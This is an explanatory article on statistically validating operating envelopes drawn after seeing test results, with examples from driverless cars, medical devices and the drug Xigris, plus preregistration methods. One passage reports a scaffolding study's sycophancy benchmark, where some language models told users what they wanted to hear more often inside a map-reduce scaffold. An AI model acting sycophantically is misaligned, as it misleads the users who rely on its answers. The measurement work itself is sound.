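# Validating operating envelopes for AI deployment that were defined after seeing test results

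## What an operating envelope is and how it comes to be drawn after testing

An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions under which people may use an AI system and its developer claims it is safe. For a driverless taxi, the conditions might be certain cities, roads and kinds of weather, and for software that reads medical images, certain patients and diseases. Hardly any system works equally well in all conditions, so a safety claim means little unless the developer states where it applies.

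Engineers can write the envelope down before they test, but often they don't, or they change it once results come in. A post hoc envelope is one whose boundary somebody chose or changed after seeing results from tests or from the field. This is often sensible, but it creates a statistical problem because results used to set the boundary tend to make the system look safer inside it than it is. Most practical experience with this problem comes from automated vehicles and medical AI, because regulators in both fields require a written envelope.

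### The envelope in driving and in medicine

*Operating Envelope Specification supports automated driving safety measurement*, a publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, builds its approach on an older and more widely used term, the operational design domain (ODD). The California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define the ODD as the operating conditions under which an automated driving system "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

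Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, had a broad operational design domain (ODD) in California in August 2026. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covered freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at every speed limit and hour, in all rain and fog. It excluded driverless operation on roads with widespread snow or ice buildup, and a map defined the permitted area. An ODD can also be very small. A vocabulary entry for the term gives the example of a feature that drives only in slow traffic on access-controlled freeways, in fair weather, where the road is in good repair and not under construction.

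In California the ODD has legal force. A manufacturer must state it in the permit application. The manufacturer must also get the DMV's approval before expanding the area where its vehicles operate, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC).

Medical devices have two terms where driving has one. The intended use is the device's general purpose, and the indications for use are more specific. DiMe's *Quick Guide on Intended Use and Indication for Use* describes the indications as the disease or condition that the device will diagnose, treat, prevent, cure or mitigate, together with the patients it is for. For example, the intended use of software that examines photographs of the retina might be to help find eye disease, and its indications might be the detection of diabetic eye disease in adults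 with diabetes. Using it on a child with diabetes, or to look for glaucoma, would then be outside the envelope, although the software would still run on those photographs.

In US law, a device's intended use depends on what the seller means it to do. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines it as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling, which can be shown by their advertising, their spoken statements or the design of the product. A specific indication can commit the seller to more than a general one, so narrowing the wording does not necessarily lower the standard the device must meet. For example, "detects diabetic eye disease in adults" is a much stronger claim than "helps to view the retina". Guidance from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, sets out how reviewers assess the effect on safety and effectiveness when a company moves from a general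 to a specific indication.

Both fields define the envelope by design or by intention, and neither definition mentions test results. In practice, the envelope is defined more loosely. *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins's guidance for car makers from a safety research programme at the University of York, starts from the conditions under which a vehicle "can be demonstrated to operate safely". A developer often learns what those conditions are only by testing, and the envelope then starts to depend on the results.

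### The safety case and its top claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating ...". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a UK defence standard. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and other British industries, including offshore oil and the railways, followed after their own major accidents.

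The top claim of a safety case, which all the evidence is meant to support, has the form "this system is safe for this use under these conditions". The envelope defines those conditions, so it is part of the claim. California's rules likewise list the operational design domain (ODD) among the core elements of a safety case for driverless testing and for deployment. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that for deployed AI systems in general, the domain is part of the claim rather than a "secondary qualification" that an evaluator adds afterwards.

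Moving the boundary therefore changes the claim. "Safe on all roads in this area" and "safe on city streets in this area" are different claims, and evaluators need to re-examine evidence collected for the first before using it to support the second.

Habli and colleagues observe that recent safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, tend to argue from what a model can do, in isolation from any specific deployment. Such an argument may still establish whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but it cannot show that a hospital or a car maker can safely use the model for a particular job, because it does not specify the job or where the model will do it.

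### Three routes to a post hoc envelope

Removing a condition after failures is the most visible way to draw an operating envelope. In early November 2026, three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and a day later another tried to pass police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV modified Waymo's permit to bar driverless operation on freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before they can return.

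The boundary a company operates within can come to differ from the written one. Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May over construction zones, reported more than a dozen incursions to the federal regulator in June, and resumed later in the year. The August ODD statement still listed freeways. Waymo could pause without amending the statement because it lets the company restrict its own operations at any time, for instance around certain road features or in certain weather.

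The second route does not require an incident. Suppose a developer tests a system in 20 conditions, perhaps 20 combinations of road type and weather, with 100 test cases in each, and requires a failure rate of at most 2%. After seeing the scores, the developer keeps every condition with two failures or fewer and publishes those conditions as the envelope. Like the freeway ban, this removes conditions where the system did badly. But the ban rested on a recognisable weakness, the handling of closures, that an engineer could investigate. Here, the developer may have no reason beyond the score for excluding a condition with four failures in 100 or keeping one with a single failure.

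On the third route, an algorithm takes recorded conditions and outcomes and returns the region in which the system appears to perform acceptably. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid make a related proposal to probe a trained model to find out where it works. They argue that a human description of the domain can mislead, because a model processes arrays of numbers, and fog or rain may affect it less than things no person would think to list. In their example, an image-recognition program labelled street art on a building as a bus. They are unsure how feasible the proposal is. Any boundary derived from performance data in this way is post hoc, because the results determine where it runs.

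### Why restricting use after testing is often right

Restricting the operating envelope after testing can still be reasonable. Some limits come from the sensors, as when cameras work poorly in bright, low sunlight, and some from the physics of the vehicle, as when water or ice lengthens the stopping distance. Engineers learn how much these limits matter by testing. Hawkins advises that if a developer cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the defined conditions, "further restrictions may need to be defined", and recommends starting with a coarse description and refining it, partly from operating experience. A rule against changing the envelope after testing would avoid biasing the statistics, but it would leave systems operating in conditions known to be hazardous.

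California's rules require less certainty for a restriction than for a permit. Before issuing a permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. But it can act on an "imminent hazard" before it knows exactly what went wrong, because the term means a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation of the risk is complete. The rules that took effect in 2026 also let the DMV act selectively. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among its powers. This difference in the burden of proof seems right, since people can die if a condition is wrongly allowed, while wrongly excluding one means losing some useful service.

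Excluding a situation from the envelope creates new things to prove. Hawkins requires evidence that the vehicle notices when the operating conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by coming to a stable stop. A sensible boundary therefore depends on what the vehicle can detect. "Freeways, except where there is construction" would have fit Waymo's failures more closely than "no freeways". But a car can obey "no freeways" with a map, while the narrower exclusion would have required the cars to recognise construction closures, which they had failed to do.

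Four failures in 100 cases can be a good reason to leave a condition out of the envelope. The error comes when the developer then presents the same test results as proof that the remaining conditions are safe. If a condition stayed in after one failure in 100, that score is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if the developer had committed to the condition before testing, because a worse score would have removed the condition from both the envelope and the evidence.

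### True rates, observed rates and the risk of a wrong certificate

The reason is that a system's observed failure rate can differ from its true failure rate. The true rate, which nobody can observe directly, is the share of cases in which the system would fail over an unlimited run of use under the stated conditions. The observed rate is the share of tested cases in which it failed, and it varies by chance. If a condition has a true rate of exactly 2% and is tested on 100 independent cases, the average result is two failures, but about 13% of such tests will show none and about 5% will show five or more.

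An observed rate also needs a denominator, such as the miles driven or the patients examined. Lin and colleagues stress that crash counts record events, and become estimates of risk only when the evaluator has defined this exposure. A fleet that drives ten times as far has more chances to crash even if each mile is equally safe.

An upper 95% confidence bound is a cautious estimate of the true failure rate, calculated from the test results. If the test were repeated many times, the bound would be at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. With no failures in 100 cases, the bound is about 3%, and with two failures it is about 6.2%. So a condition that fails in exactly 2% of 100 cases meets the requirement in the sample, but the data are still compatible with a true rate three times as high.

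The null hypothesis is the statement that a test is meant to rule out. For an operating envelope, it should be that the true failure rate is above the 2% limit. The developer must then show that the rate is within the limit, and if the evidence is thin, the envelope is not certified, however few failures turned up. The error level, commonly 5%, is the largest accepted probability of certifying an envelope that fails its requirement. A developer keeps that probability at or below 5% by fixing the envelope before seeing the test results and certifying it only if the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is no higher than 2%.

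That guarantee holds only if the test cases are independent of one another and of the choice of boundary. Video clips from a single drive share the same road, light and traffic, so 100 of them carry much less information than 100 clips from separate drives. The 5% applies to a test of one envelope fixed before the test, and it no longer holds if the same results were used to choose that envelope from many candidates.

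### Selection data and confirmation data

Selection data are the results that influenced where the boundary was drawn. Confirmation data are results that played no part in drawing the boundary and are used to test it. The distinction depends on how people used the results, regardless of what the file is called. A "test set" that nobody trained the model on is still selection data if someone looked at the scores and then dropped three conditions from the envelope.

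Selection data include the good results as well as the bad. In the example with 20 conditions, all 2,000 test cases are selection data, including those from conditions that stayed in, because the developer read every score before deciding. Similarly, if a regulator closes the freeways to a fleet in service but leaves city streets open partly because of the fleet's good record there, that record is selection data for the new, smaller envelope. Later trips on city streets can be confirmation data until someone uses them to move the boundary again. They then become selection data for the revised envelope, which has to be confirmed with other data.

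## How choosing the best results makes an envelope look safer than it is

The developer in the earlier example has 20 conditions, 100 test cases in each and a limit of 2% failures. Suppose the system's true failure rate is 5% in every condition. No envelope could then meet the requirement, but the developer does not know this and keeps every condition with two or fewer failures in testing.

If the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in 100 is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. The chance of exactly one failure is about 3.1%, and of exactly two about 8.1%. A condition therefore has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. Among 20 conditions, the developer can expect 20 × 0.118, or about 2.4, to pass. The chance that none of the 20 passes is 0.882 to the power of 20, or about 8%. So about 92% of the time, at least one condition will pass even though none is compliant.

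The rule admits only conditions with zero, one or two failures in 100 cases, and the conditions that pass average 1.6. If three pass, the developer can truthfully report about five failures in 300 cases for the resulting envelope, but the next 300 cases in the same conditions will produce about 15.

A confidence bound calculated from the same results is wrong too. For five failures in 300 cases, the upper 95% bound is about 3.5%, which is too high to certify the envelope at 2% but still well below the true rate of 5%. If the developer repeated this exercise many times, pooling the results of whichever conditions passed, the bound would fall below the true rate about 77% of the time, whereas a valid 95% bound would do so at most 5% of the time.

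### Regression to the mean

When the developer keeps the conditions with the lowest scores, a disproportionate share of them scored low by luck, and that luck does not carry over to the next test. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by one closer to the average.

Selection also makes the dropped conditions look worse than they are. A condition that the developer dropped after nine failures would average five on a second test. Someone who retested all 20 conditions would therefore see results get worse in the kept conditions and improve in the dropped ones, although neither the software nor the roads had changed. If the developer had updated the software between the tests, the update would appear to have caused both changes.

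### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The more boundaries a developer tries, the better the best one looks. If every condition has a true failure rate of 5%, a single condition averages five failures in 100 tests. The best of five conditions averages 2.6, the best of 20 averages 1.4, and the best of 50 averages 0.9.

There are usually far more possible boundaries than conditions on a test plan. Suppose each test case has five yes-or-no tags, such as night, rain, freeway, heavy traffic and roadworks. An envelope can require, forbid or ignore each tag, which gives 3 to the power of 5, or 243, possible envelopes. They overlap, so they offer fewer chances of a lucky result than 243 separate conditions would, but still far more than one.

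Testing more cases per condition makes a false pass less likely. In the table, the true rate stays at 5% in all 20 conditions, and the pass mark stays at 2% of the cases.

| Cases per condition | Chance that a given condition passes | Expected passes among 20 | Chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 5.6 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 12% | 2.4 | 92% |
| 200 | 2.6% | 0.5 | 41% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 0.03 | 3% |

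Testing more cases makes false passes less common, but it does much less to shrink the error when one occurs. A condition that fails 5% of the time but passes after 400 cases still has a reported rate of 2% or less. Conditions just over the 2% limit are also much harder to screen out. A condition with a true failure rate of 3% passes about 15% of the time even with 400 cases.

### When selection finds something real

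So far every condition has had the same true failure rate, so those that passed selection were only lucky. Real systems usually work better in some conditions than in others. Suppose that some of the 20 conditions have a true failure rate of 1%, the rest have a rate of 5%, and each is tested on 100 cases. A condition with a 1% rate will have two failures or fewer about 92% of the time. The table shows what the same selection rule produces on average if every condition kept is used equally.

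| Conditions truly at 1% | Good conditions kept | Bad conditions kept | Reported failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4 | 1.6% | 5% |
| 4 of 20 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| 10 of 20 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 0.9% | 1.5% |

When ten of the 20 conditions are good, the selection rule cuts the true failure rate from 3% across all conditions to 1.5% inside the envelope, which is within the limit, though the reported rate still understates it. When only four are good, the rule also lowers the true failure rate, but that rate stays above the limit while the reported rate is well below it.

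Whether the ten-condition envelope is acceptable depends on the claim being made. Under an average claim, the failure rate over the whole envelope, weighted by use, must be below the limit, which would normally be true here. Under an every-condition claim, the rate must be below the limit in each condition inside the envelope. That would usually be false, because there is a 72% chance that the envelope includes at least one condition with a 5% failure rate. A customer who works mainly in that condition would face a failure rate close to 5%, even if the average is below the limit.

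Scores near the pass mark are the least trustworthy. If half the conditions are good, a condition with no failures has about a 98% chance of being good, while one with two failures has about a 69% chance.

The developer does not know in advance how many conditions are good, but the spread of all 20 scores is some evidence. If every condition had the same failure rate, the scores would differ only by chance. With an average of three failures per condition, their standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, would be about 1.7. If half the conditions had failure rates of 1% and half had rates of 5%, the average would also be three, but the standard deviation would be about 2.6. Readers can make this comparison only if the developer also publishes the scores of the rejected conditions.

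A known cause, such as low sun blinding the cameras, is also a reason to expect the difference to persist. An explanation that someone thinks of only after seeing the scores is much weaker support, since people can usually think of one.

### An unreported search counts too

Suppose a developer reports only that its system failed in two of 100 cases on dry city streets by day. If the developer considered no other condition, a system with a 5% failure rate had a 12% chance of scoring that well. If the developer chose dry city streets as the best of 20 conditions, and the failure rate was 5% in all of them, the chance that at least one would score that well was 92%. The published figure and the test logs behind it are the same in both cases, so a reader who does not know about the other 19 conditions cannot tell how impressive the result is.

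An engineer can search for a favorable envelope without meaning to. They may merge light rain with dry weather, discard a day when a sensor was dirty, and decide that a harsh stop is not a failure. Each choice may be defensible, but if the engineer makes them while looking at the scores, the choices that improve the result are more likely to be kept, and nobody has a list of the alternatives.

Even a developer who draws only one boundary may have used the results to choose it from several. For example, a developer might exclude night driving because it scored badly, but would have excluded rain instead if rain had scored badly. The chance of a flattering envelope depends on every boundary the developer would have drawn under different results, including those never written down. Corrections for multiple conditions can restore the stated error level only if they cover all these boundaries.

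### Drotrecogin alfa and the patients most likely to die

A drug's approved indication is also an operating envelope. In one well-documented case, regulators narrowed the indication after seeing trial results, and later trials tested the drug in the narrower group. The drug was drotrecogin alfa (activated), a manufactured version of a human protein that reduces clotting and inflammation. Eli Lilly developed it for severe sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, and sold it as Xigris.

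*Efficacy and Safety of Recombinant Human Activated Protein C for Severe Sepsis* (Bernard, Vincent and colleagues, 2001) reported the main trial, PROWESS, which randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo and counted deaths within 28 days. On the drug, 210 of 850 patients died (25%), against 259 of 840 on placebo (31%). If the drug had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The trial stopped early because of the benefit. Stopping early for this reason tends to exaggerate an effect, because a trial is most likely to stop when the measured effect happens to be unusually large.

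The benefit varied among patients. APACHE II scores how ill a patient is from 0 to 71, and higher scores mean a greater risk of death. *Questions for AIDAC*, which the FDA put to its advisory committee, divided the patients into four groups by this score. A relative risk below 1 means fewer deaths on the drug.

| APACHE II score | Deaths on the drug | Deaths on placebo | Relative risk (95% interval) |
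|---|---|---|---|
| 3–19 | 33 of 218 (15%) | 26 of 215 (12%) | 1.25 (0.78–2.02) |
| 20–24 | 49 of 218 (22%) | 57 of 222 (26%) | 0.88 (0.63–1.22) |
| 25–29 | 48 of 204 (24%) | 58 of 162 (36%) | 0.66 (0.48–0.91) |
| 30–53 | 80 of 210 (38%) | 118 of 241 (49%) | 0.78 (0.65–0.96) |

The contrast is starker when patients are split at a single score of 25. Teaching material from the Cleveland Clinic gives death rates of 19% in both arms below that score, and of 31% on the drug against 44% on placebo at or above it. The death rate on the drug was six percentage points lower in the whole trial, but 13 points lower in the sicker half and no lower in the rest.

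The committee split 10–10 on whether the data supported approval, according to BioCentury's *Xigris regulatory update* (2001). In November 2001 the FDA approved Xigris, but only for adults with severe sepsis "who have a high risk of death (e.g., as determined by APACHE II)", as recorded in its *Drotrecogin alfa (activated)* (2003). In 2002 European regulators, relying on the same trial, instead required patients to have at least two failing organs.

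### How much of the severity analysis was planned

Lilly had planned to measure severity, but regulators chose the boundary after seeing the results. *Questions for AIDAC* lists the severity groups among the "prospectively defined" subgroups, and the FDA's clinical review shows that the main analysis adjusted for APACHE II group under both the original protocol and a version amended midway through the trial. But the trial's main aim was to show fewer deaths in severe sepsis generally, and the review calls the subgroup findings "exploratory". Before the committee voted, the FDA was still asking whether to limit the indication to patients with a poorer outlook and, if so, how to describe them.

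They could also have divided the patients in many other ways. The FDA's reviewers looked at factors including age, sex, shock, clotting problems, number of failing organs, and use of the blood thinner heparin. Some of these would have produced quite different envelopes. Among the 345 patients with serious long-standing illness, for example, 28% died on the drug and 47% on placebo. Among everyone else, 24% died on the drug and 27% on placebo.

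The statistical evidence for a difference by severity was modest. The review gives a p-value of 0.09, meaning that if the drug worked equally well in all four severity groups, chance would produce differences at least this large about 9% of the time. If there were no real differences, at least one of ten independent analyses of this kind would still give a p-value of 0.09 or lower about 61% of the time. The real analyses overlapped, so the 61% figure is only a rough guide to how little weight one such result deserves.

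The pattern also changed within PROWESS. Among the least ill patients who enrolled under the original protocol, 23% died on the drug and 10% on placebo. After the protocol changed, the figures were 10% and 14%, so the drug now appeared to help these patients. The reviewers acknowledged that the bad early result could have been due to chance, but thought it serious enough to call for more study of lower-risk patients.

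Bleeding was a separate reason for caution. In the least ill group, nine of the 218 patients on the drug had serious bleeding, and none on placebo did. It was reasonable to withhold a drug with a known bleeding risk from patients who showed no sign of benefiting, but much less justified to treat the 13-point difference among the sicker patients as a good estimate of the drug's effect on them.

### What the later trials found

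The FDA required a trial, ADDRESS, in adults with severe sepsis and a low risk of death. *Drotrecogin alfa (activated) for adults with severe sepsis and a low risk* (2005) reports that the trial stopped after enrolling 2,640 patients because it was unlikely to show a benefit. ADDRESS mainly tested patients outside the new envelope, but it included some inside it, because a person could score 25 or more and still qualify as low-risk on other grounds, such as having only one failing organ.

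There were 321 such patients with high scores. Relias Media's *Activated Protein C for Severe Sepsis and A Low Risk of Death* gives their death rates as 29.5% on the drug and 24.7% on placebo. With so few patients, the margin of error on the difference is about ten percentage points either way. The result is compatible with a small benefit but fits poorly with the 13-point benefit seen in PROWESS. Although these patients met the score cutoff, they were less ill than their scores suggest and poorly matched the PROWESS patients who had inspired the cutoff. Their death rate on placebo was well below the 44% in the high-score half of PROWESS.

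ADDRESS also included patients inside the European envelope. The European Medicines Agency's *Scientific Discussion* (2005) compares patients with multiple organ failure in the two trials. In PROWESS, 26.5% died on the drug and 33.9% on placebo, compared with 20.7% and 21.9% in ADDRESS. The agency accepted that the ADDRESS group was too small for a firm conclusion and less ill than the one in PROWESS. Its outside experts disagreed about whether the drug's benefits had been shown to outweigh its risks in patients with multiple organ failure, and noted that no trial had confirmed the result in that population.

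The agency responded by adding another post hoc boundary to the envelope. It said doctors should consider the drug mainly when they could start it within 24 hours of organ failure. Part of the support came from a study in which every patient received the drug. In that study, 23.0% of patients treated within 24 hours died, against 27.4% of those treated later. Without a placebo group, the study could not show whether early treatment made the drug work better or whether the patients treated early would have done better anyway.

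In 2007 the agency asked Lilly for a new placebo-controlled trial. *Drotrecogin Alfa (Activated) in Adults with Septic Shock* (Ranieri, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) reported the results of this trial, known as PROWESS-SHOCK. It enrolled 1,697 patients with septic shock who had needed drugs for at least four hours to maintain their blood pressure. After 28 days, 26.4% of patients on the drug and 24.2% of those on placebo had died. The European Medicines Agency's *Xigris (drotrecogin alfa (activated)) to be withdrawn due to lack of efficacy* (2011) announced on 25 October that Lilly was withdrawing the drug worldwide, almost ten years after its US approval.

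The patients in PROWESS-SHOCK did not exactly match those for whom regulators had approved the drug. The agency described septic shock as "very close, although not identical" to severe sepsis with multiple organ failure. The patients fit the European envelope well, since 97.5% of them had more than one dysfunctional organ. They fit the American one less well, because about half scored below 25 on APACHE II.

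However, the trial had planned a separate analysis of patients scoring 25 or more, which tests the American boundary more closely. After 90 days, 42.6% of these patients had died on the drug and 42.3% on placebo. With 832 patients, the margin of error on the difference is about seven percentage points either way, so the drug may still have a modest benefit, but a 13-point benefit at 90 days does not fit the data. These patients were also very ill, so the objection to the high-score group in ADDRESS is much weaker here.

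Selecting patients by severity cannot explain all of the disappointing result, because the benefit seen in PROWESS as a whole did not reappear either. Early stopping, chance and changes in sepsis care may all have contributed, and Ranieri and colleagues wrote that they could not explain the inconsistency. But the narrower indication rested on the most favourable part of a result that was probably already too favourable, and no new trial had tested the drug in that group before doctors began using it.

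## Fixing the envelope and registering the test before new data arrive

A developer can still fairly test an operating envelope drawn from test results, but must write down the boundary and decide which result would count against it before collecting new data. Precise wording matters because people can reinterpret a loosely worded boundary once the new results are in.

### Conditions that someone can check in advance

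A person or an instrument should be able to check every condition in the envelope before the system acts. For a car, "no rain" might become "less than 0.2 millimetres an hour on the car's rain sensor", and "no fog" might become "visibility of at least 1,000 metres at the nearest weather station". Someone with those readings can then tell whether a drive took place inside the envelope without knowing how the drive went.

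A developer cannot fix the envelope in advance if its boundary depends on the test outcome. If a developer claims that its system is safe in "easy cases", and treats each failure as a sign that the case was hard, the failure rate in easy cases is zero by definition. Few developers would write such a definition explicitly, but terms like "routine traffic" and "images of adequate quality" can have the same effect. A technician who re-examines a retinal photograph because the software missed the disease may well decide that the photograph was a little blurred. To prevent this, the technician should judge the quality before anyone runs the software.

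A system's own confidence score can be part of the boundary. For example, software might decline to read any image if its confidence is below 90%. This is a legitimate condition if the software computes the score before it gives an answer and the developer fixes the threshold in advance. The declined images count as lost coverage.

The envelope also applies to only one version of the system, because a new model or sensor may fail in different places. For a language model, the version should include the scaffold, which is the program that feeds prompts to the model and handles its answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six language models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside three scaffolds. One scaffold, called map-reduce, has the model split a task into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers. It lowered the same models' share of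 safe answers by an average of 7.3 percentage points. This may be partly because the scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question, so the model was answering a different kind of question.

Someone also has to check that the test used the stated model version. In the same study, 2,000 answers that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gringras had to exclude them.

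### What the envelope leaves out

Suppose the 20 conditions in the running example combine four settings (freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks) with five kinds of light and weather (dry days, dry nights, rainy days, rainy nights and fog). After the first 2,000 test cases, the developer keeps ten conditions. The envelope covers freeways, city streets and rural roads on dry days, dry nights and rainy days, plus car parks on dry days only.

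Coverage is the share of intended use that the envelope keeps. An envelope that keeps ten of 20 conditions could therefore have 70% coverage, if customers want to take 70% of their trips in those ten. The developer should state coverage next to the failure rate, because almost any system looks safe in a small enough envelope, such as a car that drives only in empty car parks at noon.

The developer should also give a physical or technical reason for each exclusion. For example, fog scatters the light that cameras and laser sensors rely on, and on rainy nights wet roads reflect headlights. Knowing the effect of fog, the developer can calculate the minimum visibility from the sensors' range and the car's stopping distance, instead of setting it wherever the scores happened to get worse. The reason also leads to a testable prediction that failures should become more common as the fog thickens.

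Sometimes the only reason for excluding a condition is the poor score. If the developer cannot explain why the system did badly in car parks at night, the document should say so. Reviewers will then know to look harder at car parks on dry days, which may have stayed in the envelope by luck.

### Average claims and every-condition claims

The developer must also say whether it claims that the failure rate is below the 2% limit on average or in every condition. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% in nine of the ten kept conditions and 5% on rural roads on rainy days. If customers use the system equally in all ten conditions, the overall rate is (9 × 1% + 5%) ÷ 10, or 1.4%. The average claim is then true, but the every-condition claim is false because the rate on rainy rural roads is above the limit.

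An average claim also depends on how people use the system. If rainy rural trips grow from 10% of use to 30%, and the other nine conditions make up the rest, the overall rate becomes 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 1%, or 2.2%. This makes the average claim false, although neither the car nor the boundary has changed. A developer who makes an average claim therefore has to state the mix of use it is based on, and check later whether that mix still holds.

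The scaffolding study contains a real example of an average hiding large differences between models. On its benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the models' average score rose by 0.4 percentage points under map-reduce, which was not statistically significant. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse than it did without the scaffold, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better, so the average would not be useful to someone deploying Opus in that scaffold.

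Most readers probably take "safe under these conditions" to mean the every-condition claim, but even that claim covers only the listed conditions, not every situation within them. For example, a system could fail more often on streets that face a low winter sun, and a test of "city streets on dry days" as a whole would hide this in the average. Dividing the conditions more finely would help, but each new condition needs its own test cases, so the developer has to stop somewhere. The natural place to stop is where there is no known reason to expect the failure rate to differ within a condition.

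### Drawing the boundary from recorded data

Some boundaries are hard to put into words because many measurements interact. A safe landing speed for an aircraft, for instance, depends on the weather and the visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-step method for computing the ODD from records of past operation. Each record is a point in a space with one axis for each measurement, such as altitude or speed.

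1. The engineers sort the records into those that belong inside the ODD and any that they know to lie outside it. They set some of the inside records aside for the last step.
2. A program merges near-duplicates among the remaining inside records, and each record that is left becomes an anchor point. Around each anchor the program places a bell-shaped curve, or kernel, which gives nearby conditions a score called the local affinity. The score is 1 at the anchor, 0.61 at a distance of one kernel width and 0.14 at two. Anchors with close neighbours get wide kernels, and isolated anchors get narrow ones.
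3. The program combines the local affinities into a single affinity for any condition: it subtracts each local affinity from 1, multiplies the results together and subtracts the product from 1. Two anchors that each give a condition 0.61 therefore give it 1 − 0.39 × 0.39, or 0.85, between them. If a point known to lie outside scores too high, the program shrinks the kernels responsible until the score is low enough.
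4. The engineers decide what share of genuine inside conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, say 5%. The program then computes the affinity of each record set aside in the first step. If there are 999 of them, the threshold is the 50th-lowest affinity. A new record from the same source will fall below that threshold at most 5% of the time.

A boundary of this kind meets some requirements of a fair test. A computer can calculate the affinity before the system acts, and the same records produce the same boundary whatever order the program reads them in. If a developer deposited the program and the data, anyone could check where the boundary lies.

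But the boundary marks where somebody collected data, which can be quite different from where the system is safe. If a fleet had driven through fog thousands of times and crashed often, it would have plenty of anchors in fog, so fog would lie well inside the boundary. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions in the records stay in, that good conditions nobody recorded stay out, and that engineers must establish safety inside the boundary separately. The 5% in the last step limits how often the method leaves out a condition that belongs inside the boundary, not how often the system fails.

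They tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true ODD was already known, so they could compare it with the computed one. With a threshold set to wrongly exclude 10% of inside records, more than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the true ODD's points for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded states never reached large areas of the true ODD.

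Gaps in the data do not reliably keep dangerous conditions out of the envelope either. In another experiment, the researchers left out all records from a region where two aircraft were within 300 feet vertically and eight seconds or less from their closest approach. The method still accepted 4.2% of new points in that region. The rate fell to 0.55% when they gave the method the region's records as examples of points outside the envelope. A cruder method, which draws the tightest convex shape around all the records, accepted 55%.

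The method uses data on where the system operated, not how well it performed, so it does not by itself create the selection bias that comes from keeping the best scores. The bias does arise if the engineers sort records into "inside" and "outside" by which ones ended in failure, because the envelope is then post hoc.

### What to register

Once the boundary is precise enough, the developer can preregister the test by depositing the envelope, the pass mark and the analysis, with a date, before anyone sees the confirmation data. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), developers should register the categories of harm, the rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling strategy and the decision criteria before making deployment decisions. A post hoc envelope also needs a record of the earlier boundaries. For the running example, a registration might look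 like this:

| Item | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The ten conditions, with the instrument and threshold that define each; the software version and sensors; coverage of 70% |
| Claim and limit | An average claim: at most 2% of drives fail, at the planned mix of use; error level 5% |
| Sampling plan | 1,000 separate drives, all after the date of registration, chosen at random from trip requests inside the envelope |
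| Scoring | A drive fails if there is a collision, a serious traffic violation or a necessary takeover by the safety driver; two reviewers who do not know the road or weather category decide, and a third settles disagreements |
| Exclusions | Only drives cancelled before the car moves; a drive with missing recordings counts as a failure |
| Stopping rule | One analysis, after drive 1,000; the developer may stop early for safety but then cannot certify the envelope |
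| Pass mark | 12 failures or fewer |
| If the test fails | No certificate for this envelope, or for any part of it, from these drives |
| Earlier boundaries | All 20 original conditions and their scores, the rule that removed ten of them, and every other boundary that the developer considered or tested |

The limit and the error level determine the pass mark. If the true failure rate were exactly 2%, 1,000 independent drives would produce 12 or fewer failures about 4% of the time and 13 or fewer more than 6% of the time. The pass mark is therefore 12, because 13 would exceed the 5% error level. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 79% chance of passing.

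The same 1,000 drives could not support an every-condition claim. With about 100 drives in each condition, even zero failures would leave the upper bound on that condition's failure rate at about 3%. To give a system with a 1% failure rate in every condition about the same chance of passing as before, the developer would need roughly 2,000 drives in each of the ten conditions, or 20,000 in all, with a pass limit of 29 failures per condition.

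A compromise that needs fewer drives would be to register a 2% limit for the average failure rate and a looser 5% limit for each condition. Testing the looser limit takes about 300 drives per condition, with at most eight failures allowed in each. This test would probably catch the rainy rural roads in the earlier example, and it would hardly ever reject a system with a true failure rate of 1% in every condition. It would not, however, show that every condition meets the 2% limit.

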